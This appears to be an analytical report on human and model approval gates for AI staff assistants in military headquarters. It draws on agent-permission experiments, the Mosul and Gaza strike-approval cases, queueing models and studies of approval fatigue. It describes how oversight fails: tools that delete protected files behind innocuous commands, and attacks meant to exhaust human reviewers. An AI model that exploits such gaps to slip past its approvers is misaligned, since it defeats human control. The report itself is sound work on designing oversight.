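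A second set of tasks exposed a more basic weakness. Each request was ordinary, such as preparing a program for use, but the tool it required also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without approval. Nothing in the command looked suspicious, because its effect depended on a file that it called. The same two words could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

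Orders that refer to a map overlay or a movement table have the same property, whether the approver is a person or a model.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, with outside connections disabled. It records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, then gives a short report to a model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, the software restores the earlier copy. Caper reduced harm in the hidden-tool tasks to 7.8%. To check whether the approver had just become stricter, the researchers paired each dangerous task with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report and only 1.0% with it, so the report had made it better at telling harmless tasks from dangerous ones.

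A headquarters could similarly rehearse a staged order in a copy of its plan database. The rehearsal would show which records changed, which trucks received new times and which units' areas they would cross, including the cavalry squadron's.

### Reverting code and recalling an order

Auto mode can let edits to project files through unchecked because programmers keep earlier versions. If an agent breaks a program, the programmer can restore the last working version. The habits that Anthropic measured developed with this protection in place. The company acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and compare it before release, and that the shift from approving each action to watching may be slower or take another form where checking is harder.

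Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from other companies' use of its models. By Claude's own estimate, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. But sending such messages would be most of a staff assistant's work at the sending tier.

Both companies limit what they claim for their systems. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's researchers hope that agents will one day have the same permissions as employees, but write that this is not yet justified.

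Even in programming, an agent cannot always undo its actions. Wu and colleagues tested a system that let the agent's commands run, showed the agent what had changed and allowed it to reverse the changes. On the 682 tasks, this resulted in slightly more harm than no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%), because an agent cannot take back a password it has sent out.

An order to the fuel trucks is like the password in this respect. Once the trucks have left, the software can still restore the plan database in a second, but restoring it does not turn the trucks round.

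## Strike approvals in Mosul and Gaza

Nobody can undo an air strike, so armed forces normally require a person to approve it first. In two recent wars, this approval changed when commanders wanted strikes faster or in greater numbers. In the battle for Mosul, in Iraq, the U.S.-led coalition let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, people still approved targets but spent only seconds on many of them.

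Neither case involved an AI staff assistant. The Mosul approvals used no AI, so they can show how a headquarters changes where it requires approval under pressure, but not how officers treat a machine's proposals. In Gaza, officers did review a machine's output, but the software rated people and wrote no orders, and the Israeli military disputes the officers' accounts.

### The December directive

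In October 2016, Iraqi forces began their attack on Mosul, which the Islamic State group (ISIS) had held since 2014. The coalition supported them with advisers, aircraft and artillery. Two months later, parts of the front had not moved for weeks and Iraqi casualties were fairly high. On 26 December the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, issued a directive that sent more advisers forward and let some of them call for strikes directly, according to Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017). A second directive followed early in 2017.

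Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, who advised an Iraqi division from a village south of the city, described the delay the change was meant to reduce. Earlier requests "would have gone through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad", he said. During the interview, an Iraqi general called to report mortar fire. Browning picked up another phone and asked colleagues at a forward base to find the mortar from the air and destroy it. He did not say how long the old route took.

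Until early 2016, nearly all U.S. strikes on ISIS that might endanger civilians needed approval from a four-star general in Florida, according to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). The Pentagon then began giving that authority to commanders in the field to save time. "Certain strikes" still needed Townsend's own approval until December, when a second change let him delegate it. The coalition did not say which strikes these were, but a legal analysis in The Cipher Brief infers that they carried a high risk to civilians.

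The U.S. Army's Mosul Study Group's *What the Battle for Mosul Teaches the Force*, written in 2017, sets out how an urgent request travelled:

1. An Iraqi commander asked an adviser for a strike. The adviser vetted the request and passed it to a strike cell, a command post that coordinated aircraft and artillery.
2. The cell decided whether the target was legitimate and estimated the harm to civilians and buildings, and a legal adviser checked the rules.
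3. The cell chose a weapon and sent the request to a joint operations centre.
4. An officer with authority to approve strikes examined it. This had to be a colonel or someone more senior, although special operations forces could use a lieutenant colonel.
5. An Iraqi officer reviewed the request through an interpreter and signed it.

This does not quite match the coalition spokesman's statement that some troops could now call in strikes "without going through a strike cell". Perhaps they skipped only the more distant cells, since even companies and battalions had their own. It is also unclear whether Browning could approve a strike himself or only ask for one more directly. The difference matters for a headquarters because a shorter route to the approver does not change who must approve the strike.

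### The same standard, applied by someone else

The coalition insisted it had not lowered its standards. Townsend called the changes "relatively minor adjustments". His spokesman said a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer still had to approve every strike, under "the same standard and due diligence". General Joseph Votel, Townsend's superior, told Congress, "We have not relaxed the rules of engagement," though he also said commanders could now delegate authority "down to the tactical edge", as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed* pointed out that the approval process had still changed.

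Both statements can be true, since a different person may apply the same rule, but that person may not judge as well. The Cipher Brief cites the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, which says that senior commanders are likely to understand the wider situation better and can draw on more resources for extra precautions. For example, a general might send a second drone to watch a building for an hour, while a colonel may not have one.

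The junior officer may know the street better than the approver, however. The Mosul Study Group found that outdated imagery sometimes led approvers to doubt a target that troops in contact could see. A building could become rubble within hours, while new images took at least several days. Some of the delay in the old system may therefore have added little safety.

The study's figure of six to eight weeks for approval applies to deliberate targets, which staffs planned in advance. The directive seems to have been aimed mainly at urgent requests such as Browning's, so that figure is not a good measure of the delay the directive removed.

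### Civilian deaths after the directive

On 17 March 2017, buildings collapsed in west Mosul, and some reports put the civilian death toll at around 200. In a briefing published by the Department of Defense (2017), Townsend confirmed a coalition strike in the area and said there was "at least a fair chance" that it had caused the deaths. He added that ISIS might have trapped people inside and rigged the house with explosives. Axios (2017) quoted the news site Task & Purpose, which suggested that the two directives might explain why Mosul could become the site of the war's largest loss of civilian life since 2003.

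The timing makes this plausible, but much else changed that winter. The advance reached the denser west of the city in February. ISIS had prepared its defences there for more than two years and used civilians as shields. Townsend told Time that advisers had begun moving from division to brigade headquarters in late November or early December, before the directive. A new U.S. president took office in January, and The Washington Times (2017) mentions reports that the White House was unofficially encouraging more aggressive strikes. Hal Brands, a former Pentagon adviser quoted in CSBA's *Pentagon Defends Targeting as Reports of Civilian Death Tolls Rise*, blamed a combination of relaxed rules, hard urban fighting and a brutal enemy. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence.

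Single incidents do not settle the matter either. *Civilian Casualties*, an entry by Airwars, a group that monitors harm from air strikes, describes an attack on a vehicle at a Mosul hospital on 29 December, three days after the directive, that killed between five and 16 civilians. The date alone cannot show whether a junior officer approved it. Serious errors also occurred under the older rules. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), which found flawed intelligence and faulty targeting across the air war, opens with a July 2016 strike in Syria.

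The benefit is just as hard to isolate. Iraqi forces advanced faster after December, but they also withdrew units to rest and retrain before attacking western Mosul.

Delegation could have raised the civilian death toll even if every approver remained as careful as before. Suppose that a coalition carries out 50 strikes a week and one in 25 kills civilians, so two strikes a week do. If faster approval allows 100 strikes a week and the rate stays the same, four will. Critics would be right that the directive had led to more civilian deaths, even though the coalition had kept the same standard. To separate the effect of less careful approval from that of more strikes, investigators would need to compare strikes approved through the old and new routes in the same districts and weeks, counting both the harm per strike and the number of strikes.

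### What officers said about Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that the army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By their account, it learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their patterns of communication, and rated almost everyone there from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

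In earlier wars, for each person the army wanted to kill at home, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior militant, find the address and confirm that the person was there. This process was long but feasible for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the army also decided to target junior members, who numbered in the tens of thousands.

The officers say that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had classified about 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. This in effect gave standing approval to Lavender's answer to the hardest question, whether a person was a militant.

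The one check that remained for junior suspects was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. An officer whom Abraham calls B. made this check by listening. He said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," and did dozens a day. He felt that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour per name, the work would take more than 4,600 shifts. The quick check could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman marked as a militant. Suppose ten of every 100 people on the list are not militants, and three of those ten are women. An officer who makes no errors will remove the three women and pass the seven wrongly marked men. B. said the most common mistake was one this check would miss, in which a militant had given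 his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

The 90% figure also applied only to the names that Lavender was producing when staff took the sample. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people above the old threshold are militants, but only 500 of the 1,000 just below it are. Adding the second group would reduce the list's accuracy from 90% to 70%. Staff therefore need to test accuracy again whenever the threshold or the model changes.

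Two of the officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The other said that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time and that in war one had to accept the software's margin of error. B.'s argument has some force, since grief and anger do distort judgement, but it supports using the software as a second opinion at least as well as it supports removing human judgement.

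Strikes received some human attention beyond the 20 seconds. B. said that permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", meaning the expected harm to civilians. But according to the officers, the army had simplified that step too, by setting in advance how many civilians a strike on any junior militant was allowed to kill. Two of them said the limit was up to 15 or 20 in the first weeks, and B. said that it rose and fell.

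### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected these claims in an April 2024 reply to the *Guardian*. It wrote that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes three human decisions. A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification. An operational commander, who is never the analyst, then decides whether to strike. The procedures require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike and prohibit approval by category. A listing in Lavender cannot be the only basis for an attack.

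Much of this describes what the rules require, so it cannot show whether officers did what the witnesses describe. On some points the two accounts directly conflict. The IDF denies having a system that predicts who is a militant, but Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described one. The system compared people with lists of known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. The lecturer did not use the name Lavender, and he too stressed that people made the decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

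### Later reporting

The most substantial later evidence is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It supports parts of both accounts. Sixteen of those interviewed described databases, including Lavender, that listed suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the IDF's description than to Abraham's rating machine. But at least eight officers said that checking varied between units. Some units would confirm that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

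If practice varied this much, B. may have described his own unit accurately but not the whole army. A force-wide average time per decision could hide rushed decisions in some units, because a few careful units would raise the average.

Kingsley also found that authority had moved to lower ranks in Gaza. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to order strikes on thousands of lower-value targets and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. Senior commanders had to approve only exceptional cases, such as targets close to a school. So in Gaza, unlike in Mosul, delegation seems to have come with a shorter review. The army later took back some of this authority. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, and by late January they needed it for nearly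 all deadly strikes on such militants.

These changes make it hard to say how many deaths Lavender caused. Airwars, which Kingsley cites, counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented. The higher civilian limit, large bombs, fewer warnings and poor estimates of who was indoors could all have added to the death toll, even where officers had identified the right man.

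In late 2025 Abraham repeated the main claims on a +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. He said the check for a man's voice had been the only supervision of Lavender's choices for many months, whereas his article had emphasised the first weeks. He also said he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone. That makes invention less likely, but sources from similar units could still give a lopsided picture. In its October 2026 update, the IDF maintained its denial and gave no figures for review times or refusals.

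### Which records would show the difference

The same two changes could happen in the brigade that sends fuel trucks along Route Cedar. If the commander lets the night-shift captain approve route changes, authority moves down, as in Mosul, though the captain may check the map as carefully as the operations officer would. If the operations officer keeps the authority but checks only that the departure time is still in the future, the review becomes less thorough, as the witnesses describe in Gaza. That check would never catch an order that leaves out the cavalry squadron.

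A log that records only when a request arrived and when somebody approved it may not show whether a faster approval came from a shorter wait or a shorter review. Suppose a request used to wait 40 minutes for a distant officer, who then studied it for five. Delegation might cut the wait to two minutes and leave the five minutes of study unchanged, for a total of seven. The total would also be seven minutes if the request waited six minutes and 40 seconds and the officer looked at it for 20 seconds. The software therefore also has to record when the approver opens the request.

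| Record | Authority moves down | Review shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's name and rank | Changes when the order takes effect | Stays the same |
| Wait before anyone opens the request | Falls | May not change |
| Time from opening to decision | Stays about the same if care does | Falls, perhaps to seconds |
| Evidence that the approver opened | As much as before | Little or none |
| Refusal rate | Could rise or fall | Falls towards what the remaining check can catch |
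| Reasons for refusal | As varied as before | Nearly all the same |

The most revealing entry may be the reason for refusal. If B.'s account is right, his unit's records should give the same reason for almost every rejected name, that the target was a woman. If the IDF's account is right, they should show analysts rejecting names for many reasons, such as an outdated address or a phone that now belonged to someone else. They should also include cases where a superior overruled an analyst who had relied on Lavender alone.

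Refusal rates are harder to interpret after delegation. An officer close to the front may refuse fewer requests because the requests are better, or because a partner under fire is difficult to turn down. Browning said he took a threat to the Iraqi general "just as seriously as if we are under threat". Such closeness speeds up the response, but a headquarters should check whether it also makes an approver reluctant to refuse.

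Some of these records probably exist, because the coalition archived all its strike requests in Mosul in case anyone accused it of destroying buildings unnecessarily. The archive could show who approved each strike and when, but perhaps not how long the approver looked at the request. It also would not include requests that advisers turned down over the phone before anyone wrote them up.

Approval times can also mislead. An officer who has watched a building all morning may properly approve a strike in 20 seconds, and a file can stay open for ten minutes while its reader is on the phone. Investigators would need to recheck a sample of decisions, including refusals, using the original evidence. For a staff assistant, the log should also record each change of model, threshold or instructions.

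## Reviewers under workload: delay, attention and error

When drafts arrive almost as fast as one person can read them, reviews can shrink to a few seconds without anyone ordering it. In a simple queue, the delay grows sharply as the arrival rate approaches the reading rate, which tempts the reviewer to read faster. Experiments with pilots, drone operators, cadets and members of the public show what people miss under such conditions. None of the participants was approving orders in a headquarters, and most were making quick choices about a single picture or instruction. The results are therefore better evidence that hurry causes errors than of how many errors an operations officer would make on a busy night.

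### How a queue builds up

Suppose that one officer approves everything an assistant stages and needs two minutes per draft on average, so the officer can handle 30 an hour. If drafts arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, the average time in hours from a draft's arrival to the officer's decision is

T = 1 / (30 − λ)

| Drafts per hour | Officer's time spent reviewing | Average time to a decision | Average number of drafts on hand |
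|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 |

Drafts arrive at random and sometimes cluster, so the officer needs spare time to clear the backlog. At 20 drafts an hour the officer has 20 spare minutes in each hour, but at 29 only two. The average delay therefore rises by 14 minutes between 20 and 27 drafts an hour, and by another 40 between 27 and 29. At 30 or more, the queue never reaches a stable average length.

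If the officer receiving 29 drafts an hour halves the review time to one minute, capacity rises to 60 drafts an hour and the average delay falls from an hour to 1/31 of an hour, or about two minutes. Nothing else a tired officer could do alone would reduce the delay as much. But the formula measures only delay, not what the officer has stopped checking, such as whether the convoy order's recipients match the units on the map.

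The model assumes that drafts arrive independently and that review times vary widely, with many short ones and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the officer takes drafts in order of arrival and never rests, that nobody withdraws a draft, and that conditions stay the same long enough for the average to settle. Some of these assumptions overstate the delay. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average delay would fall from an hour to about 31 minutes. Drafts would also wait less if the officer began a shift with no backlog, because at 29 drafts an hour the queue takes days to reach its long-run average.

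Bursts of drafts lengthen delays. If an attack doubles arrivals from 20 to 40 drafts an hour for two hours, it leaves a backlog of about 20, which the officer needs roughly two more hours to clear after the pace returns to normal. An enemy could cause such a burst deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear out human reviewers. In a headquarters, a stream of false sightings could have this effect if the assistant proposed a response to each one.

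A delay in review can itself cause a failure. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any estimate of how many drones one person can control must account for the time the drones spend waiting for that person. A convoy order that waits an hour for review may likewise reach the officer after the trucks should have left.

### Acting with consent or unless stopped

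Human-factors researchers distinguish management by consent, in which automation acts only after a person agrees, from management by exception, in which it acts unless a person stops it in time. The staging tier is management by consent, and the sending tier with a short delay is management by exception.

Workload affects whether people prefer management by consent, where the automation waits for approval, or management by exception, where it acts unless someone overrides it. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most respondents strongly preferred consent, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference moved towards exception when workload and time pressure were high or the task was less critical. A headquarters should therefore expect requests for looser permissions when it is busiest, and would do better to decide on them during a quiet period.

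A person can consent to an action without understanding it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight descents in which air traffic control sent instructions. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed these conflicts and so failed to stop the automation, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out wrongly, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected.

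Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete every altitude restriction the pilot has entered for the descent, and pilots often don't notice. In the convoy case, an officer might approve a new departure time without realising that the software will also cancel a drone booked for the old one.

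The review also describes a simulator study that closely parallels the difference between drafting and staging. Pilots whose system automatically loaded incoming instructions into the flight computer knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an impossible instruction, such as one to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, they intervened late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. This supports the suspicion that re-entering an order by hand helps people notice errors. But a pilot re-enters only a few numbers, and a clerk who pastes in half a page may absorb much less.

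Olson (1999) reports in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* that pilots detected conflicts less well when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. General warnings to distrust an assistant may therefore achieve little unless the screen also shows what an order will change.

Olson and Sarter tested only consent. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues compared consent with exception in two small studies, reported in Vincenzi's *HPSAA II* (2004), a volume of conference papers. In the first study, 16 people supervised two or four simulated drones. They checked whether software had marked the right objects in images, accepted or rejected new routes, watched a status light and responded to unidentified aircraft. With four drones, they faced 116 events in 16 minutes, or about one every eight seconds. Under exception, the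 software acted by itself after 40 seconds for an image and 15 seconds for a route.

People performed about equally well under consent and exception. But the comparison was weak because people took only about 12 seconds per image and so nearly always answered before the software acted. Doubling the number of drones had a clearer effect. People worked more slowly, left drones in dangerous areas for longer and reported a higher workload.

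The second study, again with 16 people, included shorter limits of 15 seconds for images and 10 for routes. The software then decided 12.4% of the images by itself, compared with 1% under the longer limit. With the short limit, people rated their workload higher and hurried through the images, although exception was supposed to reduce workload. Ruff and colleagues suggest that people felt pressured because the software might act wrongly when the countdown ended. An officer with 30 seconds to cancel an order may feel the same pressure, and may find this more tiring than an ordinary approval.

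In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell studied a task closer to military staff work. Twelve people, including students, reserve officer trainees and serving personnel, each supervised four simulated armed drones that followed an air tasking order. Each person used one of four decision aids, with three people per aid. The most automated aid gave up to 30 seconds' warning, then armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action. Occasionally a chat message removed a target from the order, and the operator had to make sure no drone attacked it.

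Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busier sessions, which had 13 unexpected events, and one in the quieter sessions, which had seven. The busier sessions offered more chances for this error, nominally 36 against 24, but the error rate still rose from about 4% to 19%. People who had the veto made more of these errors than those with the two intermediate aids, but so did people who fired everything by hand. The differences between aids were not statistically significant, though with three people per aid, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

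These studies therefore do not show that consent produces better decisions than exception. The argument for consent is that an order waits when nobody is paying attention, whereas under exception it goes out. Cummings and Mitchell make a similar distinction, suggesting exception for reconnaissance but doubting that it is acceptable where a wrong action could release a weapon.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

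Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and the picture showed only some of the features.

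In most rounds, participants answered and then received advice. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answer in 23% of these rounds. They did so more often when the aircraft was hard to see, when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and when they had done badly during practice.

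People with a moderate AI background were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice, with a 25% chance of doing so, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. But among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background were right in only about half of the changes that made a difference, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This might mean that a short introductory course gives staff more confidence than judgement, but the survey can't establish that because it compared different people and did not train anyone.

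In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

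The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets volunteered, took the survey three years after the public did, and knew more about AI. They also responded sensibly to information about testing, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. It could therefore be useful for a staff assistant's approval screen to show how well the current model did in tests on that kind of order.

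Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds is about what they would have got by counting every easy round with AI advice. Some of the "rejections" may therefore be cases in which the participant was already right and had no reason to change.

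The task also differs from an approval gate because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer at the staging tier sees the assistant's finished order first. The War College team that started from the software's plan found that plan hard to abandon, so the survey results may understate how often officers would accept a wrong order.

### When language-model agents ask too often

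Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the tendency of people who supervise language-model agents to stop paying attention after many requests. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's test with professional testers, who refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the job itself is part of the problem, because the same person has to pursue a goal with the agent, permit its actions, check its accuracy and foresee the consequences. In the brigade, an operations officer is in this position when approving convoy changes while directing an attack.

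Failure reports suggest that the wording of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often review worked, but they suggest that a headquarters that only reduces the number of requests will solve only part of the problem.

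*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models why sending more actions to a human can make a system less safe. In its hypothetical example, a guard program that refers 500 actions a day to a person can have a worse outcome than one that refers five, because the person tires. For instance, suppose ten of an assistant's 500 staged orders contain a serious error. If the software refers 100 orders, including eight of the bad ones, an attentive officer who catches 90% of those eight stops about seven. If it refers all 500, a tired officer who catches half of the ten stops only five. The paper's results come from a model applied to scored data, not from observing people, so they don't show how many requests an officer can handle before attention falls.

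### What the remedies cost

The queue model gives a rough idea of how several remedies would affect delay. The table assumes that each officer still needs two minutes per draft unless otherwise noted.

| Arrangement | Average time at 20 drafts an hour | Average time at 29 drafts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| One officer who spends one minute per draft | 1.5 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
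| One officer, with a third of drafts no longer needing approval | 3.6 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Two officers who share one queue | 2.3 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Two officers who both check every draft, one after the other | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| One officer, with a planted error added every two hours | 6.3 minutes | 2 hours |

At 29 drafts an hour, removing a third of the approvals saves nearly as much time as halving every review. At 20 an hour it saves only about half as much, but at either pace the officer can still read the remaining drafts properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* supports this with its model, and Anthropic's test supports it indirectly, because attention fell as requests accumulated. The headquarters could remove the wrong third, for example by exempting FRAGORDs because officers almost always approve them. It could also remove too many approvals, since Olson notes that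 people monitor automation poorly when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much.

The drafts that remain should be easier to judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that people review plans before agents carry them out, and that agents flag irreversible actions and state their uncertainty. The researchers who built Caper tested a related idea in programming and found that reporting a command's actual effects greatly improved a model's decisions. For a convoy order, the software could list the units along the route that the order does not reach. This would take a few seconds and might lengthen the officer's review, but the officer would spend the extra time on the part of the order most likely to be wrong.

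Grouping similar drafts also reduces the number of separate decisions. An officer could look at ten route changes on one map and see that two convoys will meet on the same bridge, or that several small changes have left a road without an escort. None of the experiments above grouped approvals. At 29 drafts an hour, the first draft in a group of ten waits about 19 minutes for the tenth, so urgent orders would need to bypass the group. The officer should also be able to reject one order without delaying the other nine. Otherwise, the officer may approve a bad order because the rest of the group is good.

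A second officer can reduce delay or errors, but not both. If two officers share the queue, each draft still gets one full review and the hour's wait almost disappears. If both must check every draft, they may catch more errors, but the average wait doubles. How many more they would catch depends on whether they miss the same ones. If each independently misses a fifth of the errors, only 4% will get past both. If they look at the same screen and neither opens the map, they will both overlook the cavalry squadron. Anthropic's testers and its automatic reviewer overlooked many of the same dangerous commands, so the 4% figure needs testing. It would make sense to give the second officer a different task, such as starting from the map instead of the order, and to reserve double checks for orders that are hard to reverse.

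Planting errors in drafts measures a reviewer's attention but does not restore it. Anthropic's test shows that the method works with paid testers, but a headquarters should not plant errors during an attack. The added drafts cause trivial delay when the officer has spare time but double the average wait at 29 drafts an hour. One planted error every two hours gives six in a 12-hour shift, which is too few to judge anybody. Ten shifts would give 60, enough to measure a true detection rate of 80% to within about ten percentage points.

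A time limit that ends in no action prevents an outdated order from taking effect, but it becomes expensive just when the headquarters is busiest. In the queue model, the share of drafts that take longer than *t* hours is

P = e^(−(30 − λ)t)

With a half-hour limit, fewer than 1% of drafts would expire if 20 arrived an hour, about 22% if 27 did, and 61% if 29 did. The real shares would be lower, because expired drafts leave the queue and shorten the wait for the rest. Even so, a rule that seemed harmless in a quiet exercise could cancel a large part of a night's orders in battle. Ruff and colleagues tested limits that led to action when they expired, so their finding about pressure may not apply when the default is to do nothing. In the convoy case, however, doing nothing sends the trucks towards the damaged bridge, so an officer might feel just as hurried. Warning a second approver halfway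 through the limit would reduce this risk.

Automatically returning the assistant to a lower tier when the reviewer is overloaded can make the queue worse. Suppose the assistant normally sends 15 fuel reports an hour by itself while the officer reviews 20 other drafts. If the software detects that the officer is falling behind and moves the fuel reports to the staging tier, the officer will receive 35 drafts an hour but can handle only 30. Moving from staging to drafting also adds work, because somebody must then enter each order by hand.

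Such a rule works better if it also reduces the number of proposals. For example, the assistant could stop suggesting minor improvements to routes and stage only changes that someone has requested. When overloaded, one participant in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets, while another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. Two people are very little evidence, but the example suggests that a headquarters should decide before the battle which kinds of work the assistant will stop first, so that officers can keep reading the rest.
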